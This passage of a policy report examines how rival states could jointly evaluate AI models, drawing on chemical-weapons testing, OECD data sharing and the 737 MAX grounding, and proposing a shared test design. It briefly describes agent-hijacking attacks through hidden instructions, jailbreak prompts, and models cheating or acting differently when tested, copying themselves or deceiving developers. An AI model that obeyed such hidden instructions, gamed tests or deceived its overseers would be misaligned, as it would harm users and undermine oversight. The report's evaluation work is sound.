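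China has not joined either. It has its own rules on good laboratory practice, but different ministries have run separate inspection programmes, which makes it harder to present one national system for others to evaluate. It has also required some environmental tests of new chemicals to be done in China, using organisms from China. Even so, some Chinese laboratories have let European authorities inspect them because the laboratories wanted foreign customers.

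Full participants use each other's data, which is the second degree of acceptance, and they have bound themselves to do so. But they haven't promised to reach the same conclusions. Brazil, for example, can accept a foreign study of a weedkiller's effects on fish and still decide for itself whether its farmers may spray the product, even if another government reads the same study and decides differently. Shared methods and inspections make the data credible, and the savings give governments a reason to keep their commitment.

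### The Boeing 737 MAX

The regulator in the country where an aircraft is designed does most of the safety checks. Other regulators then validate that regulator's certificate, often after a more limited review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the main regulator for Boeing aircraft. Under a 2017 agreement with the United States, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) could rely on much of the FAA's work, and the FAA could rely on some of the CAAC's.

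A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manual.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | The CAAC grounded the aircraft in China; the FAA told other regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy |
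| 12 March 2019 | The European Union's regulator suspended flights |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounded the aircraft |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA cleared it to fly again |
| 27 January 2021 | The EU's regulator cleared it |
| 2 December 2021 | The CAAC approved the design changes |
| 13 January 2023 | A Chinese airline resumed passenger flights |

On 11 March nobody yet knew why the Ethiopian aircraft had crashed. The CAAC pointed out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The FAA wanted firmer evidence of a connection between the crashes, and it grounded the model after satellite data and wreckage provided some. The two regulators knew much the same facts but disagreed on how much doubt about a model's safety justified grounding it.

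The crashes also exposed a weakness in the original certificate. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In October 2019 a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including the CAAC, found that Boeing had not evaluated the software as a complete system in the documents it gave the FAA. The FAA therefore didn't understand well enough how the software worked. Foreign regulators that relied on the FAA had unknowingly accepted the gaps in Boeing's information.

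China then insisted on checking the aircraft for itself. The CAAC said it had to approve the design changes, and it wanted proper training for pilots and clear findings about the crashes. It held a test flight in August 2021 and approved the changes just over a year after the FAA. Trade disputes with the United States and weak demand for flights during the pandemic may have lengthened the delay, so distrust may not explain all of it. But the European regulator also did its own review, which makes it harder to dismiss China's as just political.

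Before the crashes, China's reliance on the FAA was a clear case of use, the second degree of acceptance. China stopped relying on the FAA within a day of the second crash, and for this aircraft it resumed only after the CAAC's own review. It could resume mainly because it had the right to recheck. Relying on the FAA had also been less risky because China had kept its power to ground aircraft. Both countries also stood to gain from recognition, since China was developing its own airliner, the C919, and wanted to sell it abroad.

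### What made the results acceptable

The three cases suggest four conditions that make foreign results easier to accept.

| Condition | Chemical weapons | Chemical safety data | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared method | The same proficiency tests for every laboratory | Common guidelines and laboratory practice | Broadly similar certification rules |
| Local testers | Laboratories in 24 countries, including China | Laboratories in participating countries | China's own aviation regulator |
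| Reciprocal benefit | Protection against chemical attack | Lower costs and foreign customers | Each country can seek approval for its aircraft abroad |
| Right to recheck | Duplicate samples | Audits on request | A separate review and test flight |

Three cases can't show which condition matters most, but they do show that neither local laboratories nor a shared method is enough to make a state accept another's tests. Russia had two laboratories with top grades and still rejected findings, and the CAAC and the FAA disagreed about what to do even when they had similar evidence. Reciprocal benefit probably explains why India, which has laboratories with studies to sell, joined the OECD's system.

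The consequences of a result also matter. Assad's government was accused of gassing its own people, and better laboratory methods were unlikely to make it accept the finding. A pesticide study affects a company's sales, which a government can tolerate more easily. Most AI evaluations are closer to the pesticide study, but a government may treat an important AI company as part of its national strength. A finding that a military had used an AI model in an attack would be much closer to the accusation against Syria.

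### How far the comparison with AI holds

The organisers of a chemical proficiency test know which seven chemicals are in the samples, so they can tell when a laboratory misses one. Nobody knows the full extent of an AI model's ability to break into a network. Suppose CAISI got a model through 17 steps of a simulated attack and the Shanghai AI Laboratory got it through 12. CAISI's elicitation was probably better, but a third tester might get the model to step 25. AI evaluators are harder to grade than chemists because a low score can be due to a weak model or a weak tester.

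Open-weight AI models are easier to share than chemical samples. A soil sample may deteriorate and is limited in quantity, but every laboratory can have an exact copy of GLM-5.2. Closed models are less dependable because the developer can change the model or its safeguards between tests, so two laboratories might disagree because they unknowingly tested different versions.

The systems for testing chemicals and aircraft also work much more slowly than AI models change. The OPCW's latest completed proficiency test took about five months, and the FAA took 20 months to clear the 737 MAX. An AI test that took as long as the FAA's review would be even less useful to buyers than the UN panel's annual reports. The OECD can take years to agree on new test guidelines, which would be far too slow for a hacking test.

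Rules about how testers work last longer. The OECD's principles of good laboratory practice date from 1981 and have needed only one major revision, in 1997, even though laboratory equipment has changed a lot. A requirement to write down the test plan before starting and keep every record would make as much sense for next year's AI models as for this year's. Such rules can't settle how much elicitation is enough, but they would let outsiders see how much a tester had done.

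The biggest difference is what a rival laboratory gains from receiving something to test. A Chinese laboratory can identify a tiny amount of a nerve agent but can't use it to attack anyone, whereas if it received the weights of a closed American model without safeguards, it would have the model itself. Aviation is a closer comparison for closed models, because Boeing let Chinese officials test-fly a modified 737 MAX without giving them the means to build one.

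## How to design a test that rival states could both accept

Members of the Network ran three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 that are the closest thing so far to a shared AI test. China did not take part, but the exercises show how much even friendly institutes can disagree about a test.

### The Network's joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. Two more exercises followed in 2025, and Singapore led the work on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the February exercise, which tested chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July exercise, which tested AI agents. Every member except the United States took part in the language tests in both 2025 exercises.

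In February Singapore gave two open-weight models the same risky requests in ten languages. The requests covered privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime, and some tried to jailbreak the model. Another model rated each answer as acceptable or not, and speakers of each language checked the ratings.

In July, the models worked as agents, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending money. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but exposed the agents to hidden malicious instructions, or were easy to carry out carelessly.

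| | February 2025: chatbots | July 2025: agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One closed and one open-weight, both unnamed |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Test items per language | Up to 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average share of acceptable or safe results | 85% and 74% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between judge models and people | Up to 19% of answers | 15–41% of tasks |

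The exercises used different models and tasks, so the lower scores in July don't show that AI had become less safe. An agent could also lose marks in July for failing a harmless task.

Grading caused some of the biggest disagreements. In February, Japan's institute had people check one model's answers to 400 prompts in Japanese. They accepted 319, while the judge model had accepted 359, so changing the grader moved the score by ten percentage points. Across the languages, judge models often wrongly accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

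The human graders also disagreed with each other. An English-speaking grader thought one answer about disabling copyright protection was too vague to act on, while a French-speaking grader thought a similar answer was detailed enough. In July the graders had to decide whether an agent could safely send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. A Chinese and an American laboratory could easily disagree in good faith on a question like that.

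Translation changed some of the tests. In Malay, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds much less suspicious. Canada's institute translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers under Canadian law. One prompt was meant to get the model to breach T. S. Eliot's copyright, which had already expired in Canada.

To test agents, the institutes also had to translate parts of the agents' tools. When they translated a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. Canada's institute found that agents sometimes looked safer in Farsi than in English only because they were worse at following the attacker's instructions.

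Australia graded the Mandarin answers. A Chinese institution could have contributed something useful here without seeing any secret material.

### Three institutes run the same hacking tests

The July exercise also included hacking tests, led by UK AISI. These are a better template for a cross-bloc test because UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute each ran the AI models themselves. The three institutes used two open-weight models and two public benchmarks, Intercode (79 tasks) and the harder Cybench (40 tasks). They agreed on a common set-up, then each changed one setting at a time to see how much it mattered.

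Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly raised the scores, although UK AISI has found elsewhere that bigger budgets raise models' measured capability. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. The better model solved about 68% of Intercode and about 10% of Cybench, so a government that saw only the first figure would judge the danger very differently from one that saw only the second.

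The models also sometimes passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another. On Intercode, this happened on 39 of the 79 tasks for one model and 45 for the other. Running more than five attempts did little to reduce the uncertainty.

The institutes found faults in the tests as well. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues' summary of the hacking tests also contains an error. In their detailed analysis, raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, hurt Model E but not Model F, but the summary swaps the two models. Allies can correct a slip like this with an email, but a suspicious rival might take it as a sign of careless or dishonest work.

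The United States did not take part in the July exercise, but the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has similarly used UK AISI's Inspect software, so sharing tools seems fairly easy even when sharing results is not.

### Who controlled the joint tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., November 2026) examined what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. For the July exercise, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud such as phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and provided the grading framework. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is rich, so a lack of money can't fully explain this division of work.

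Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the test, and be free to analyse and publish its results. China would probably insist on all three. If a Chinese laboratory only graded Mandarin answers on Singapore's computers, it would have little more reason to trust the final score than if it had not taken part.

Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. Since then the members have published mainly guidance on how to test.

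### The 2026 consensus

In February 2026 the Network set out eight points of agreement. Some cover purpose, repeatable methods, realistic performance, uncertainty and languages. The members also agreed that evaluators should report each evaluation separately, explain the main findings in language policymakers can understand, and check the quality of their own work, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did. Reading transcripts would have caught the mistake over the file name.

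The members left five questions open, as UK AISI reported:

- whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how an ability could lead to real harm
- what to test first when money and staff are limited
- which information to share
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, such as an app, and not only the model inside it

Three institutes published answers to some of these questions in July. France's institute advises evaluators to first identify the decision a test is meant to inform, and to start with quick, cheap tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use applications built on models, so testing the model alone can miss risks users will face. Canada's institute addressed what to share.

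The Network's first guidance document, also from July, covers only automated evaluations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that these score each answer without direct human judgement, often with another language model. These judge models often disagreed with people in the joint tests, so two rivals would need human graders for any answer that isn't clearly right or wrong.

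A Chinese laboratory should have no trouble with the content of the eight points, but it might object to their origin, because CAISI said in February that the consensus reflected many of its own efforts and promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Chinese and Western testers could avoid this problem by writing the same rules into a new document of their own.

### Proposals for working with rivals

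*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four dangers of working with a rival. Joint research might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technologies, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They judged verification and writing common protocols easier to share than evaluations. Verification means checking that a claim about an AI system is true, such as a laboratory's claim that it reported an audit accurately. A common protocol might define what counts as an AI incident. Rivals can write a protocol from knowledge they already share, so neither has to reveal anything new.

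Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can jointly test some subjects with fairly little risk to national security, including false or biased content. But a low-risk subject can still be politically unacceptable to one side, as with CAISI's test for Communist Party narratives.

Their paper has 22 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, but none from a Chinese institution, and it doesn't represent any government's policy. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, have more support from Chinese scientists. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI, including copying itself without human approval, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving its developers or regulators. At the Venice meeting that September, they called for research into how to verify safety claims. Bengio and Andrew Yao signed both statements.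 The signatories spoke for themselves, but the red lines give test designers a list of dangers that leading scientists on both sides already accept.

Singapore would be a plausible neutral host. In 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from several countries, including China and the United States, drew up the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of safety research priorities. It has also run the Network's language tests and worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. But no government appears to have published a plan for a US-Chinese test there, and Beijing might not consider Singapore entirely neutral because it belongs to the Network.

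### Start with an open-weight model

The testers should begin with a model whose weights are public, so each side can run it on its own computers. The two sides can confirm they have the same model by comparing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. If the hashes match, neither side can blame a difference in scores on a secret update.

This choice adds little security risk because attackers can already download the model. The main danger is that the testers might develop a better way of using the model and publish that too.

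Starting with open-weight models avoids unequal access. Testing one Chinese and one American model, such as GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss, would also address the complaint that American agencies' public evaluations are mostly of Chinese products.

Closed models could be tested later, under tighter rules. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution. The inspectors see enough to check a claim, and both sides know in advance what they will see. A supervised test of a closed model could similarly let visitors ask only agreed questions and take away only agreed records. They could check less than they could with access to the weights, but the test wouldn't give a rival the model.

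### Test dangers that both sides recognise

Agent hijacking is a good first subject because no government wants an AI assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an email and sends its passwords to the attacker. CAISI has tested Chinese models for this weakness, and CAICT has begun testing whether agents refuse malicious tasks. Another good subject is whether a model cheats or behaves differently when it recognises a test, which Chinese safety guidance already lists as a risk.

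Either subject carries some risk, because a realistic set of hijacking attacks could help criminals. Testers can reduce that risk by starting with published attacks and keeping any new ones private until developers have had time to respond.

If Chinese and Western experts decided together what to test, the United States would no longer define the risks alone. Other countries could also contribute tasks, as Kenya did on fraud. Fraud matters to ordinary users and is illegal almost everywhere, so it is easier to agree on than political questions.

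The testers should leave political content out of the first round. Countries that want to know how a model answers questions about Taiwan can test that separately, so a political dispute doesn't delay a test of password theft.

### Decide what to disclose

Testers can disclose their method, their scores and the test items, and each carries a different risk.

The method should include the agent software, the prompts, the token budget, the number of attempts and the grading rules. Without these, the other side can't interpret a low score. The risk is in sharing elicitation techniques, which can also have commercial uses. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved test results and later became part of some commercial systems. The first test could therefore use only published techniques, even if both sides then slightly underestimated the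 model.

The two sides should exchange scores for each item as well as totals, because two laboratories can both report 60% and still disagree about whether the model got dozens of tasks right. Item scores show an attacker where a model is strong or weak, so the published results might include only the totals for each subject.

Test items are harder to share, because future models may learn them. Sharing is easier when the model being tested is a published open-weight model, since its weights can't change. Once both sides have agreed on the model's fingerprint, each can write half of the new items. They can exchange fingerprints of the items before testing and the items themselves afterwards. Neither side could then secretly replace a question that the model it favours had failed. This would answer the objection to CAISI's private PortBench test, but the testers would need new items for the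 next model.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian institute published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and trust the results. A test for rival states should meet that standard for everything except the most dangerous items, and the two sides should agree on those exceptions before they see the scores.

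### Decide who grades and who publishes

A program should grade the answers wherever possible. Many hacking tests, for example, hide a code inside a target computer, and a model passes if it finds the code. The grader's nationality makes no difference to the result, but both sides should still read the transcripts in case the model cheated.

Refusals and harmful advice need human graders. Having multinational teams grade answers without knowing which model wrote them is a familiar safeguard against bias, but the Network hasn't always blinded its graders. In February, Japan's graders could see the model's identity and the judge model's verdict. By July, the institutes were keeping the judge models' verdicts on a separate sheet. A cross-bloc team should also agree in advance on what counts as a pass, and publish the number of disputed answers instead of folding them into an average.

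Human grading creates a security risk because graders may read working attack code or instructions for a crime. Tests of the most dangerous subjects would need graders with security clearance, which would make a mixed Chinese and American team almost impossible.

Neither government should be able to veto publication. Each institute could send the other its report, wait 30 days for comments, and then publish both. The institutes could cut only technical details that might help an attacker. The delay would give developers and defenders time to respond, although nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

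These rules would let other countries see the results and stop a government from withholding results that embarrassed it. They wouldn't stop an American politician from using a bad score to demand a ban on a Chinese product. Chinese companies would have less to fear if the first report gave their model a score without a pass mark and included an American model alongside it.

### Why dangerous abilities are the hardest to test together

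A joint test of a model's ability to help make a biological weapon would raise several of these risks at once. To write a good question, an expert has to know which step in the process is difficult, and the answer key has to contain the solution. A rival that received the test would learn something about weapons even if it never ran an AI model.

The test could also help someone build a more dangerous model. A developer could try different training methods and keep the one that scored highest.

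Some cyber tests require secret information about the country they are meant to protect. To estimate whether a model could shut down a real power grid, testers may need to know how that grid works and where its defences are weak. The US government would be unlikely to give that information to a Chinese laboratory, even if it thought well of the laboratory's staff.

Public hacking exercises avoid most of these problems because anyone can already study them. But governments learn less from these exercises about the threats that worry them most.

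Bucknall and colleagues note early evidence that testers can keep their questions private in a secure computing environment. More modestly, each government could run its own secret biology test on the same open-weight model and report only whether the model gave a beginner meaningful help, using a definition both had agreed beforehand. Neither could properly check the other's work, but if their results differed, both would at least know they had a disagreement worth investigating.

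### An invented example

In an invented example, a Western and a Chinese institute test the same open-weight model on the same 400 hacking exercises. Each uses its own agent software and grader, and gives the model one attempt per exercise. The Western institute reports success on 248 exercises (62%), and the Chinese institute on 200 (50%).

| | Chinese institute: success | Chinese institute: failure | Total |
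|---|---|---|---|
| Western institute: success | 168 | 80 | 248 |
| Western institute: failure | 32 | 120 | 152 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The institutes disagree on 112 exercises. That alone is not suspicious, since models in the Network's hacking tests often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. But if chance were the only cause, the disagreements should split roughly evenly, with about 56 in each direction. In fact they split 80 to 32. A paired test, which looks only at the exercises where the two results differ, gives

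z = (80 − 32) / √(80 + 32) ≈ 4.5

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about six times in a million, so the two tests must differ in some way.

The institutes then share their methods. The Chinese institute reruns the exercises with the Western agent software and settings, and its score rises to 59%. When it also uses the Western grader, the score rises to 61%. Using the same agent software and settings closes nine points of the gap, and using the same grader closes another two, leaving one point unexplained.

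A one-point difference is four exercises, which could easily be due to chance. If the institutes still disagreed on 40 exercises, 22 one way and 18 the other, z would be only about 0.6.

The split between nine points and two is less certain, because it may depend on which change the Chinese institute made first. The Western institute could check the split by running the test with the Chinese set-up and seeing whether its score fell by a similar amount. Using the same grader could also give both institutes the same wrong score. In the Network's Japanese test, for example, the judge model accepted 40 answers that people rejected. The institutes should therefore check a sample of the answers by hand.

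If those checks turned up no other problem, both could honestly sign a statement like this:

> We tested the same model on the same 400 exercises. We obtained scores of 62% and 50% when we each used our own methods, and 62% and 61% when we used the same agent set-up and grader. Most of the original difference came from the agent set-up.

The Western institute could add that its set-up was better at bringing out the model's ability, but not that the Chinese institute had hidden a dangerous result, because the evidence suggests that different software caused the gap in scores. The Chinese institute could add that 50% was a fair result for its usual set-up, and perhaps a better guide to what an ordinary user would achieve. It could no longer suggest that the Western institute had made up the higher score, because it had reproduced that score itself to within a point.

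Neither side could sign a statement that the model was safe, or that the same methods would give a reliable score for a closed model it hadn't tested. They could still disagree about whether a model that solves three-fifths of these exercises is too dangerous to release. If a treaty banned any model that scored above 55%, this one would be banned under the Western set-up but allowed under the Chinese one. The treaty would therefore have to specify the set-up and the grader as well as the threshold.
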